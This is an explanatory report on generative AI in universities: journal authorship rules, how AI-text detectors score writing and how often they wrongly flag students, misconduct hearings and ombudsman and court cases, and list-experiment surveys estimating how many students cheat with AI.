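By January 2023, a few research papers had listed ChatGPT as an author. That month, the journal Nature ruled that no such tool could be an author, reasoning that authors are accountable for their work and software can't be. Researchers could still use AI if they disclosed it in the paper. Science also refused AI authors and at first banned AI-generated text, but in November 2023 it began to allow such text with disclosure.

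Two bodies whose guidance many journals follow took the same view of authorship. In February 2023, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) added that an AI tool can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. In May, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) said journals should require authors to disclose AI use when they submit a paper.

By 2026, publishers usually allowed AI use with conditions. Ansari's sample includes 18 documents from bodies other than universities, mainly publishers and sector agencies. Among them are the policies of ICMJE, COPE and Springer Nature, Nature's publisher. Eleven of the 18 permit AI within limits, and none prohibits it by default.

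The journals' reasoning doesn't carry over to coursework. If software can't take responsibility, the human author must answer for every sentence, including those a machine wrote. That accountability may be enough for a journal's readers, who mainly need the findings to be right, but coursework also has to show what the student can do. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) draws a related distinction between the AI Assessment Scale, which sets out what students may do, and disclosures in published papers, which should record how the text was produced.

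### Second-language writers

Özgür Çelik, who teaches English at Balikesir University in Turkey, argues in *AI policies are repeating every mistake of plagiarism policies* (2026) that universities are treating some students as unfairly as they did under earlier plagiarism rules. He writes that universities used to punish "patchwriting", or copying a source with light changes, although nearly every novice writer goes through a stage of doing this. He adds that universities report international students for misconduct at two to three times the rate of domestic students, although the two groups commit it at similar rates.

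His main example is a rule that allows AI for brainstorming but not for generating text. The rule helps a native speaker who struggles for ideas but not a second-language writer who struggles for words, even though it looks neutral. An international postgraduate in Wonkhe's research described using AI to make sure their ideas came across as intended in a language they were not used to.

Illingworth's reading of UK policies gives the comparison some support. He collected 96 policies on one day in February 2026 and read 19 closely. Seven of the 19 were part of a university's misconduct rules, and he judged six of those to be oriented toward detection. In every case he examined, the university had added AI to existing misconduct rules. He made these judgments alone, and he chose the 19 for variety.

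However, universities have kept some of what they learned about plagiarism. Bertram Gallant and colleagues describe a gradual shift from the "catch and punish" approach that was dominant around 2005 toward teaching students how to use sources, though they add that not all instructors have changed their approach.

Language is also often part of what a course teaches and grades, so a student who has AI write the sentences may learn less and lose marks. This is a good reason to limit AI help with language, and Çelik accepts much of it. He does not want second-language students to generate their essays with AI. He asks universities to state whether an assignment tests language, subject knowledge or both, and to decide on that basis how students may use AI.

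With a graded scale, an instructor who wants to test only knowledge of history can choose level 3, which lets every student use AI to correct their prose, while one who teaches academic writing can choose level 1. The objection is therefore stronger against applying one limit to every assignment than against limits in general. Level 3 still won't help students who can't write a first draft in English. If an instructor lets them write it in their own language and have AI translate it, the instructor has to decide whether the translation is new content.

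## AI detectors, accusations and misconduct hearings, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 many universities tried to enforce their new rules with AI detectors, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many of them already used, added a detector to it that year.

### How a detector reaches a score

Chatbots write by estimating how likely each possible next word is and then choosing one, usually a fairly likely one. Their text therefore tends to be predictable. Many detectors measure this with perplexity, which Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, describe loosely as a language model's "surprise" at the next word. If a model gives the N words of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

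perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a language model gives every word in a text a 1 in 10 chance, the text has a perplexity of 10, and less likely words raise that number, to 50 if each has a 1 in 50 chance. Detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI, along with low "burstiness", meaning little variation in sentence length and structure.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) sorts detectors into three families. The simplest apply a cut-off to statistics computed from the text. Zero-shot detectors make more elaborate comparisons, for example between the probabilities that two models give the same text. Classifiers are trained on large collections of human and AI writing and use whatever patterns separate the two.

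None of these methods identifies a source. When a plagiarism checker finds a match, a misconduct panel can compare the essay with the original. A chatbot's essay usually has no original, so the panel has only a score. Chambers and Kelley add that it's hard to know which features of a text produced the score, and that reading it as the detector's degree of certainty can be misleading. An accused student has nothing specific to rebut and has to offer other evidence, such as notes and drafts.

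### How often detectors are wrong

A detector can flag human writing (a false positive) or miss AI writing (a false negative). Users can trade one error for the other by adjusting the detector's threshold. A stricter threshold flags fewer human texts but lets more AI text through, as Chicago Booth explains in an account of one audit.

The best-known evidence of bias is a 2023 study that its lead author describes in Liang (2025), *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems*. The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors made almost no mistakes on the American essays but flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector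 and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had unusually low perplexity, meaning that their wording was easy to predict, which suggests that the detectors mistook a limited vocabulary for machine writing. But the two groups also differed in age and essay topic, so language may not explain the whole gap.

Commercial detectors have since become much more accurate. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) audited three commercial detectors (GPTZero, Originality.ai and Pangram) and one open-source detector. Pangram made almost no errors, while the open-source tool flagged up to 78% of human text as AI-written in some conditions, according to BFI's summary of the paper (2025). The texts included reviews, news, novels and résumés but no coursework, and the commercial tools were less accurate on passages under 50 words.

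In 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested the same three commercial products, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. The Decoder reports that the human sample consisted of 495 passages by 99 authors, all from before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. Each product missed at most 0.7% of the text that AI had written from a simple prompt. With a sample of 495 passages, a detector that flagged none could still plausibly have a false positive rate of up to about 0.6%.

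Admissions essays are closer to student work. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) covers 7,462 applications to an American master's program from 2020 to 2025. Any flag on an essay from before ChatGPT was almost certainly an error. Although each applicant submitted at least five essays, GPTZero wrongly flagged one or more from only 0.8% of the applicants from before ChatGPT, and Pangram from only 0.3%. The study found no higher error rate for international applicants, so the 61% figure from 2023 is a poor guide to the best current products.

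These low rates depend on counting only the clearest verdicts. GPTZero can also label a text "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. When Isley and colleagues included mixed labels and lower-confidence verdicts, the error rate per essay rose about tenfold. A university that treats any trace of AI as suspicious will therefore accuse many more honest students than one that acts only on the clearest verdicts.

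Free detectors can be far worse. Park and colleagues tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts written by non-native English speakers between 2018 and 2022. False positive rates on the same texts ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers also tested a professionally edited version of each manuscript. Editing raised one detector's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%. The author and content were unchanged, so the detectors were responding partly to style. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts, and the study did not include the leading commercial products.

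Evidence of bias against autistic writers is weaker. Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of those from general forums. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the detector was several generations old. Chambers and Kelley also had to infer from the forum whether a writer was likely to be autistic.

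A detector can also mislead a panel when it correctly detects AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a test of two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on abstracts of papers from 2013 to 2015. Neither flagged any of the originals. After an AI tool had lightly edited the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. If a course allows students to polish essays with a chatbot, a detector may correctly identify AI's influence on an essay's wording even though the student broke no rule.

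Students can also evade detectors, so a low score does not show that a person wrote the text.

Experienced readers cannot replace detection software. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. GPTZero had classified as AI-written 68% of the essays that the officers thought more likely to be AI, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. The test treats GPTZero's classifications as correct, but GPTZero made too few errors on the early essays to explain this much disagreement.

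### Why the share of cheaters matters

A detector with a low false positive rate can still lead to many false accusations. Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through a detector in a course that bans AI, and AI wrote 100 of them. The detector catches 80% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 80 guilty students and 9 innocent ones, so about one flagged student in ten is innocent. If it wrongly flags 5% instead, it flags 45 innocent students along with the same 80 guilty ones, so more than a third of the flagged students are innocent.

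In general, if p is the share of essays that AI wrote, c the share of those that the detector catches and f its false positive rate, then

innocent share of flagged students = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + cp]

The table keeps c at 80% and changes the other two.

| AI-written essays per 1,000 | False positive rate | Guilty students flagged | Innocent students flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
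| 20 | 1% | 16 | 10 | 38% |
| 20 | 5% | 16 | 49 | 75% |
| 100 | 1% | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| 100 | 5% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 500 | 1% | 400 | 5 | 1% |
| 500 | 5% | 400 | 25 | 6% |

When fewer students cheat, a larger share of the students a detector flags are honest. The same score is then weaker evidence of cheating, and a misconduct panel rarely knows how common cheating is in the class. A teacher who checks only essays that already look suspicious, such as those that cite books that don't exist, makes fewer false accusations per flag because a larger share of those essays are AI-written.

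The risk also adds up over a degree. An honest student who submits 30 essays, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, has a 26% chance of at least one if the errors are independent. But the errors may not be independent. If a detector reacts to a particular style, it will flag a few honest students repeatedly and most of them never.

### Adoption and retreat

At first, some universities acted on detector scores alone. Michaels's *AI in universities* describes a student in Manchester whose university investigated them in 2023 because Turnitin had flagged an essay, although the marker had raised no concerns. The student was not a native English speaker and did not get to see the report. The students' union at the University of Melbourne told the student magazine Farrago that there was "a lot of panic" in the months after the detector was introduced in 2023.

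Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, and calculated that the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them even at the 1% false positive rate the company claimed. It also objected that Turnitin had not explained how the detector worked. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work* reports that Turnitin has given a higher rate, 4%, for individual sentences and declined to let Bloomberg test the service.

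Australian Catholic University stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025. RNZ (2025) quotes its deputy vice-chancellor as saying that about a quarter of all misconduct referrals in 2024 were dismissed after investigation, and that the university immediately dropped any case in which the detector was the only evidence. Students in those cases were not penalised, but they had still been accused.

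Other universities have kept detectors but limited how staff can use them. Melbourne told Farrago that a Turnitin report "alone is not a sufficient basis" for an allegation, and that staff must consider other evidence before reporting a student. The students' union wants a stricter limit because it does not think the tool is reliable enough for its result alone to justify even a concern.

The wording of UK university policies now emphasizes teaching. Illingworth also counted keywords in all 96 policies he had collected, and classed 83 as mainly about education, 9 as balanced and 4 as mainly about detection. This method probably overstates the shift, because the most common education keyword was "learning", which appears in most university documents whatever their purpose. Illingworth concluded that a policy's place in the rulebook is a better predictor of what it does than its vocabulary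 is.

Abrahams and McVitty (2026), in *Keeping the learning real in the AI age*, also report a move away from detection. They reviewed policies and held three round tables in September 2026, two with university leaders and one with student representatives. Abrahams works for Studiosity, which sells study support to universities and so has a commercial interest in their moving away from detection.

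### What replaces the score in a hearing

A university that doesn't trust a detector needs another way to establish what a student did. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (November 2026) reported on the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities. It found that they increasingly rely on declarations, admissions and vivas (oral exams in which staff question a student about the suspected work), with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect.

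Declarations, vivas and admissions all come from the student. Declarations are the weakest evidence, since most students at King's Business School left theirs blank. A panel can learn more from vivas and admissions, but complaints to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, show how universities have misused them.

Under the OIA's *Casework note*, the university has to prove misconduct on the balance of probability, meaning that it was more likely than not, and the student doesn't have to disprove it. The OIA expects staff to share all their evidence in advance, including detector reports, and to understand the software's limits. Staff should ask how the student prepared the work as well as test what they know, and allow for the time that has passed. They should also consider whether disability or a first language other than English might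 have made the writing look suspicious.

In one case from July 2025, a university questioned an international student in a viva after Turnitin flagged their coursework. The university shared none of its evidence beforehand, and it asked about the subject but not about how the student had worked. The student said that a long delay had affected their memory and that they had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, believing the rules allowed it. The university gave the work a zero. OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) reports that the ombudsman upheld the student's complaint, partly because the university had relied on the viva alone.

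In another case, the university said that an international student had admitted in a viva to using AI to translate and paraphrase, and relied on that admission, but the transcript showed only that the student had used Google to find synonyms. The OIA partly upheld the complaint and noted that the university had not considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. It left in place a separate finding that another person had given the student too much help.

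Comparing an essay with a student's earlier work can also go wrong. One panel made this comparison for an autistic student but did not show the student all the essays it had used or properly consider their notes and planning. The detection software that flagged this essay had also flagged an earlier one, and the university had accepted then that no AI was involved. After the OIA upheld the student's complaint, the university reconsidered and found no misconduct. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026), a blog post from a UK think tank, concludes that the student used no AI on either occasion. That is plausible but goes slightly further than the university's second finding, which was only that there was no misconduct.

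Even false references, which chatbots often produce, don't prove that a student used AI. One postgraduate blamed them on poor record-keeping and supplied the real sources and earlier drafts. The university still failed the student for the module without explaining why it found this evidence unconvincing. It agreed to reconsider the case after the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) questioned its reasoning.

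The ombudsman, the OIA, does not always side with the student. It rejected a complaint from a student who received a zero after admitting in a viva to using AI in a dissertation, because the university had also considered draft notes and the student's written and oral responses. According to the OIA, the student was disappointed to get no credit for being honest. Such outcomes are fair to other students, but anyone facing a viva also learns from them that admitting AI use can count against them.

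These cases are examples of how hearings fail, and they can't be used to estimate how often that happens. The ombudsman says it still receives few complaints about AI, almost all from students who have been through a misconduct procedure.

American courts usually leave academic decisions to universities, but they can intervene when a university ignores its own rules. In January 2026, a New York trial court did so in the case of Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University. According to the decision, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Supreme Court, Nassau County, 2026), Newby submitted a history essay in November 2024 after getting help from a tutor in the university's support program. The professor gave it a zero and reported Newby for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%.

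Newby denied using AI to write the essay, though the professor reported that Newby had mentioned using Grammarly. Newby also submitted results from two other detectors that had classed the essay as human-written. The university's integrity officer still found a violation and ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day, the professor wrote to Newby that he had expected the officer to decide independently, but that the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. The same officer later rejected Newby's appeal.

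The judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record. She held that the professor's email had undermined the accusation, that the university had denied Newby an adviser, and that the officer had not considered the other detectors' results. She also held that Newby had no real appeal, because it went to the person who had made the original decision. Adelphi had argued that the professor relied on long experience as well as on Turnitin, which the university called "reliable, accurate and an important tool", as Newsday reported.

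The court criticized the officer for ignoring two competing scores, and so treated such scores as evidence that a university should weigh. It did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector works. Newby's case therefore supports students' claims to a fair procedure more than it supports a ban on detectors. The law firm Steptoe contrasts it with Yang v. Neprash, in which a court sided with the University of Minnesota in a dispute that did not depend on a detector.

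### Fear of false accusation

Honest students have reason to worry even if few ever face a hearing. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers were twice as likely to say so as white or Latino teenagers. The survey covered school-age students and relied on their own word that the accusations were false.

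Abrahams and McVitty write that earlier research projects by Wonkhe and Studiosity each found that academic integrity issues caused students stress and anxiety. Students at Abrahams and McVitty's own round table wanted a system they could understand and trust. Gracie Otley, an officer of the students' union at Manchester Metropolitan University, argues in *Students just need to know where they stand on AI* (2026) that the main challenge is now students' confidence. These accounts make it credible that fear is common, but they come mostly from people who represent students or study the problem, and they do not show how much trust in staff has fallen since 2022.

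Fear of accusation can change what honest students do. The student in Wonkhe's focus groups who worked all night without AI may have given up help that her department permitted. Others have reason to keep every draft, which some universities require, in case they need to prove their innocence. Illingworth found no UK policy that simply states that the university trusts its students, and describes the usual approach as conditional trust, which students earn by declaring their AI use, keeping evidence and submitting to checks. The university formally has to prove misconduct, but a student without drafts may struggle to answer the charge.

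Whether this weakens the norm of honest work depends partly on how well a detector separates honest students from cheats. In the example of 1,000 essays, the detector flags 80% of students who use AI and 1% of those who don't, so honesty is still much safer. But a student who writes an essay alone and then corrects the English with a permitted AI tool may be almost as likely to be accused as one who had a chatbot write the whole essay, and so has less to gain from following the rules.

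## Estimates of how many students cheat with AI

Misconduct cases are a poor guide to how common AI cheating is, so many researchers survey students instead. But even in an anonymous survey, a student who handed in a chatbot's essay may deny it because of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) suggests that students may hide cheating because universities can punish it, sometimes with expulsion, and because admitting it can hurt their reputation and self-esteem.

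This bias makes rates from direct questions too low, and the answers alone can't show by how much. It could also distort trends, because if cheating becomes less shameful, more students may admit to it even if they don't cheat more.

### How a list experiment works

Researchers use list experiments to reduce this bias. Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, ran one with UK undergraduates in August 2024. It had five steps:

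1. Newton divided the students into two groups, of 616 and 640.
2. Both groups read the same six harmless statements, for example that they wore glasses or contact lenses for reading.
3. The group of 640 also read a seventh statement, that they had used AI tools to cheat on a university assessment in the last 12 months.
4. Each student reported how many of the statements were true for them, but not which ones. A student who answered "3" had therefore admitted nothing.
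5. Newton subtracted the first group's average count from the second group's.

If the groups are alike, the harmless statements add the same amount to both averages, and only the cheating statement can make them differ:

estimated share who cheated = average count with the extra statement − average count without it

The average was 0.219 higher in the second group. This amounts to about 140 extra "true" answers among 640 students, so Newton estimated that 21.9% had cheated with AI.

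A student who counted all seven statements would still have admitted cheating, and one who counted none would have denied it, so Newton offered "0 or 7" as a single option.

According to Nguyen and Goto, the method depends on three assumptions: researchers assign students to the groups at random, students count the sensitive statement truthfully, and its presence does not change how they answer the harmless ones. Newton only approximated random assignment, filling the groups in alternating batches of about 100 students.

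### How precise the estimate is

Students' privacy comes at the cost of precision. The researcher sees only a small difference between two averages, and students' answers to the harmless statements vary for reasons unrelated to cheating. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance from one sample to the next. For a list experiment it is

standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

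where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of their counts. In Newton's study it was 6.5 percentage points. The 95% interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, is 21.9 ± 1.96 × 6.5, or about 9% to 35%.

Newton also asked the first group directly whether they had cheated with AI, and 8.9% said yes, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. A list experiment would need about 48,000 students, nearly 40 times as many as Newton's, to be as precise.

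Newton's estimate is therefore good evidence that a substantial minority of these students thought they had cheated with AI during the year, and that most did not. The best guess is about one in five, but the data fit one in ten or one in three almost as well. The data also can't show whether AI cheating was more common in the UK than in a country with an estimate of, for example, 15% or 30%.

### Vietnam, May 2023

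Nguyen and Goto collected 1,386 responses to their list experiment at Thai Nguyen University between May 9 and 12, 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. The control group read four harmless statements, such as having received the top grade in a subject, and counted an average of 1.821 as true. A second group read the same four statements plus one about having cheated in assignments or tests by using ChatGPT, and counted an average of 2.058 as true. The difference gives an estimate that 23.7% of respondents had cheated this way, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 37%.

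When Nguyen and Goto asked the control group directly, 9.6% admitted to cheating with ChatGPT. They describe the list estimate as almost three times as high. The 14-point gap is barely statistically significant, with a confidence interval from less than 1 point to almost 28. Students probably hid some cheating, but perhaps much less than the threefold difference suggests.

A third group read a statement about intending to cheat with ChatGPT in the future. Here the two methods gave similar estimates, 21.6% by list and 22.5% by direct question. When asked directly, students were more than twice as likely to admit planning to cheat as to admit having cheated. Fear of punishment could explain this better than shame, because a university can punish past cheating but can do little about a plan. These students had reason to be careful, since their university gave first-time offenders a failing grade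 in the subject and expelled repeat offenders, and its schools had sent out the survey through their internal systems.

Nguyen and Goto also compared men with women, and newer students with older ones. Their estimate for men was 35%, more than three times the figure for women. But these comparisons split an already imprecise estimate into smaller groups. For women in their first two years, the results imply that about −10% had cheated, which is impossible. A negative estimate can arise if, by chance, fewer of the harmless statements are true of the students who see the extra statement than of the other students. The results are therefore weak evidence of a real difference between men and women.

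### The United States, spring 2024

Chirikov, Smirnov and Kizilcec published the largest study in Science in May 2026, based on a spring 2024 survey of more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 public research universities. At least 9% of students who used AI had cheated with it. The rate was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users.

Accounts of the study differ on whether such rates refer to all students or only to those who used AI. Kapoor gives the 9% as a share of AI users. The biology education researchers Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell give the biology rate as 5% of students in *Why timing matters for research into students' GenAI misuse* (Times Higher Education, 2026), without limiting it to those who used AI.

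Kapoor's version fits the other evidence better. The University of Pittsburgh's *Artificial Intelligence Preliminary Report* (2025) gives results from the same spring 2024 survey program, including these figures for 11 other universities:

| How often students used AI that year | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Never | 33% |
| Several times a year | 27% |
| Several times a month | 22% |
| Several times a week | 13% |
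| Daily | 5% |

The 9% probably refers to AI users, who made up about two-thirds of students, which would mean that about 6% of all students had cheated with AI. For 9% of all students to have cheated, the rate among those who used AI only a few times a year would have to be about 10%, even if weekly users cheated as often as daily ones. That is unlikely, because the rate among monthly users was 7%.

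The 26% rate also applies to a small group. If daily users were 5% of students, daily users who cheated were only about 1.3% of all students. Chirikov told Kapoor that the study can't show whether frequent use leads students to cheat or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more.

Chance matters much less here than in the other two studies because the sample is so large. But a larger sample can't correct for untruthful answers, and detailed results from one campus suggest that some students gave them. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) ran a list experiment in spring and summer 2024 using the same three harmless statements as the Pittsburgh survey, which were about having assigned readings on AI ethics, hearing classmates mention using AI, and often explaining AI tools to classmates. One randomly selected group also read a fourth statement, that they had handed in AI-generated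 content as their own, "knowing it may not be allowed".

| Number of true statements | Harmless statements only (1,487 students) | Cheating statement added (1,431 students) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 14% |
| 1 | 51% | 44% |
| 2 | 31% | 34% |
| 3 | 10% | 8% |
| 4 | not possible | 1% |

The averages are 1.43 and 1.39, which gives an estimate of about −3%, with a standard error of 3 points. Chance could explain a negative result that small, but it is very unlikely to explain the increase in zeros from 8% to 14%. Honest answers wouldn't explain that increase either, because an extra statement can only raise an honest student's count or leave it unchanged.

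Some students probably answered zero because the cheating statement made them wary of the whole list, which was entirely about AI. If all three harmless statements were also true of a student who had cheated, the only honest answer was 4, which revealed the cheating. Newton's unrelated statements and combined "0 or 7" option reduced both problems.

The UCLA results come from a single campus where only 15% of students responded, so they don't invalidate the national estimate, but they are a reason to treat 9% as a minimum. Chirikov also calls the figures conservative, because students could report unauthorized use only if they recognized that it was not allowed.

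### The United Kingdom, August 2024

Newton recruited students through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had to be in at least their second year, so that most would have taken assessments that counted toward their degree. Newton excluded anyone who failed two attention checks, one of which asked them to pick the AI tools they had used from a list of invented names. Students aged 20 or under made up 24% of the sample but 52% of the population it was meant to represent. Adjusting for age raised the share of students who directly admitted cheating with AI only from 8.9% to 9.2%.

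The gap between that rate and the list estimate of 21.9% could be due to the different choices the two questions offered, rather than to students concealing their cheating. Students who were asked directly could say that they had used AI but did not know whether it was cheating, and 9.4% chose this. Those in the list experiment had to either count the statement as true or leave it out. If every unsure student had counted it, the list estimate would have been about 18% without anyone hiding anything, which is well within the margin of error around 21.9%.

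Newton's study therefore can't separate concealment from uncertainty. The Vietnamese study is better evidence of concealment because its direct question allowed only a yes or no answer.

Newton also converts the percentages into numbers of students, from about 100,000 to almost 650,000. Much of this range comes from using two different populations. For the lower number, Newton applies 8.9% to about 1.1 million undergraduates beyond their first year, the group Newton surveyed. For the higher number, Newton applies the list estimate to all 2.94 million students in the UK, including first-years and postgraduates. The list estimate gives about 240,000 when applied to the 1.1 million undergraduates.

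### What respondents call cheating

A list experiment can make students more willing to admit to cheating, but they still have to decide whether what they did was cheating. Each of the three studies put the sensitive statement differently:

| Survey | What the statement described | List estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, May 2023 | Cheating in assignments or tests by using ChatGPT | 23.7% of all students |
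| United States, spring 2024 | Submitting AI-generated content as one's own work, knowing it might not be allowed | At least 9%, probably of AI users |
| United Kingdom, August 2024 | Using AI tools to cheat on any university assessment in the last 12 months | 21.9% of all students, 26.4% of AI users |

Among AI users, the UK estimate is almost three times the US one, although researchers collected both in the same year. A British student could count an AI-written plan or an answer in an online quiz as cheating, whereas the American statement covered only submitted content. The gap therefore doesn't show that British students were less honest.

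Chan and Brownell argue that this narrow wording also distorts comparisons between subjects. Many biology assessments use questions with a single correct answer, and they think students who get such answers from a chatbot would not report having submitted AI-generated content. Students who write essays or code have more opportunities to submit such content. The low rate in biology could therefore reflect how biology courses assess students. This is plausible, but some students may have read "content" broadly enough to include short answers.

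Students may read the phrase "may not be allowed" to mean either that the instructor had banned AI or that the rule was unclear. A student who read it the second way could truthfully count the statement as true without having broken any rule.

Newton's students defined cheating differently when they described what they had done. The most common theme was planning, with 44 comments. One student had asked ChatGPT for an essay plan, written the essay in their own words and called this "not cheating". Another, who was dyslexic, had AI turn their own notes and ideas into first drafts, then rewrote them and considered this cheating "by technicality". Newton put both comments under planning, but the second student had relied on AI for more of the writing.

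Students also disagreed about whether using AI for explanations was cheating. One who had asked it questions when stuck, to check they were doing the work correctly, said it was. Another, who had used ChatGPT to understand the material and work out how to approach a problem, was unsure. A third had used it to paraphrase their essay and said they had "never used it to cheat". Each of these uses could be allowed or count as cheating, depending on the course's rules. Yet 85% of Newton's full sample agreed that they knew their university's rules on AI.

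The clearer cases included 29 comments that Newton classed as describing submissions produced mostly by AI. One student said they had cheated by giving ChatGPT a PDF and asking it to write the essay.

A survey's result can be too high or too low because students' ideas of cheating differ from their courses' rules. Imagine a class of 100 students in which ten hand in a chatbot's essay and another 20 ask a chatbot for a plan but write the essay themselves. The first ten all think they cheated, and so do half of the other 20. If everyone answers truthfully, a survey that asks about "cheating" will find a rate of 20%. But the share of students who broke the rules is 30% if the course bans all use of AI and 10% if it allows AI for planning.

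Asking about specific acts avoids some of this confusion, but the result depends on which act researchers ask about. *Adapting University Policies for Generative AI* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Paustian and Slinger in which 39% of students said they had used AI to answer exam or quiz questions, and 7% said it had written entire assignments for them. The 39% may include students who weren't cheating, since some instructors allow AI in quizzes and exams.

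### Why the estimates are out of date

All three list experiments describe students in 2023 and 2024, and researchers do not appear to have published a comparable one with data from 2025 or 2026. Chirikov told Kapoor that the spring 2024 survey already felt like it was "from a past life". Chan and Brownell point out that chatbots became able to work with images and audio in May 2024, during the survey, and that models better at reasoning came out that September.

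Students also used AI far more often in 2026 than in 2024. *Research paper* (2026), a blog post about a survey from spring 2026, reports that 84% of undergraduates used generative AI at least once a week. At the 11 universities in the Pittsburgh report, 18% used it several times a week or daily in spring 2024. The surveys had different samples and answer options, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

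Despite this growth, the 26% cheating rate among daily users in 2024 may not apply to most students now. The daily users in 2024 were a small group of early adopters who may have been unusually willing to cheat. Students who have since made a habit of using AI may use it mostly for permitted work.

Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* describes more recent research based on what students say openly. The researchers concluded that most students who use AI are honest most of the time and try not to submit its output directly. They may be right, but students who break the rules have reason to deny it.

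## Whether cheating as a whole has increased since 2022

Cheating with AI has almost certainly increased since ChatGPT's release, but cheating as a whole may not have. The evidence from before and after the release comes from a few surveys, universities' misconduct records and students' grades. These sources show different trends, partly because they measure different things.

### Plagiarism at Western Sydney University, 2004 to 2024

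The longest series comes from Western Sydney University in Australia, where the psychologist Guy Curtis and colleagues have run the same survey every five years since 2004. In each round, students read short scenarios describing seven forms of plagiarism, such as copying from a book without citing it. They say whether each is plagiarism and how often they have done something similar. Different students answer each time, which makes this a time-lag study (Curtis and Vardanega, 2016, *Is plagiarism changing over time?*).

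*Does AI mean more uni students are plagiarising their work?* (Curtis, 2026) reports that the share of students who had plagiarized at least once fell from more than 80% in 2004 to 57% in 2024. In 2024, the researchers also asked about copying text from AI without acknowledgment. About 14% of students had done this, but it was the only form of plagiarism for just 2%.

It's unclear whether the 57% includes copying from AI. *A cópia ao alcance de todos* (2026), in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, puts the 2024 total at 59.6%. The difference is close to the 2% of students who had copied only from AI, so the higher figure may include AI copying and the lower one may not. Both are below the 64% that The Conversation's *Plagiarism is not always easy to define or detect* gives for 2019, so the trend is downward either way.

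Most of the fall in plagiarism came long before ChatGPT. *Is plagiarism really on the rise?* (2021) reports that plagiarism declined between 2004 and 2014 but was about as common in 2019 as in 2014. By 2024 it had fallen only another 4 to 7 percentage points, depending on which total is right. The survey is therefore better evidence that plagiarism did not rise after 2019 than that it kept falling.

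A fall in plagiarism also doesn't necessarily mean students became more honest. Curtis writes that most plagiarism was accidental 20 years ago, when universities taught students less about the rules, and that most of it is now deliberate. Suppose 40% of the students who plagiarized in 2004 knew what they were doing, and 70% did in 2024. The share of all students who knowingly plagiarized would then have risen from 32% to 40%, even though the share who plagiarized at all fell. These percentages are invented, but they show that better training in citation could hide a rise in deliberate cheating.

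At Western Sydney, 88% of students who had copied from AI recognized this as plagiarism. But the scenario was easy to judge because it involved copying AI text word for word. Students may be less sure about outlines or edited drafts.

The survey has other limitations. It covers plagiarism but not exam cheating or unauthorized collaboration, which were among the most common kinds of misconduct in New Zealand in 2022. It moved fully online in 2014, and McCabe suspected that the same change in his own surveys led fewer students to admit cheating. No round took place between 2019 and 2024, so the effects of the pandemic and of AI fall within the same interval and are hard to separate.

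For the 2024 round, the researchers added five other Australian universities, which brought the sample to more than 2,100 students. Students copied from AI at similar rates at the two universities that used AI detectors and the four that did not. Curtis concludes that detectors don't stop copying. Six universities are too few to establish this, and those with detectors may have adopted them because they already had more AI copying.

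### Harvard's senior surveys

In a much-repeated survey result, 47% of Harvard seniors said they had cheated, which suggests that cheating has soared, but the two later classes reported much less cheating. Austin Sarat, a professor at Amherst College, cited the 47% figure in June 2026 in *47% of Harvard seniors admit to cheating*. He dated the survey to 2024 but did not mention the later results.

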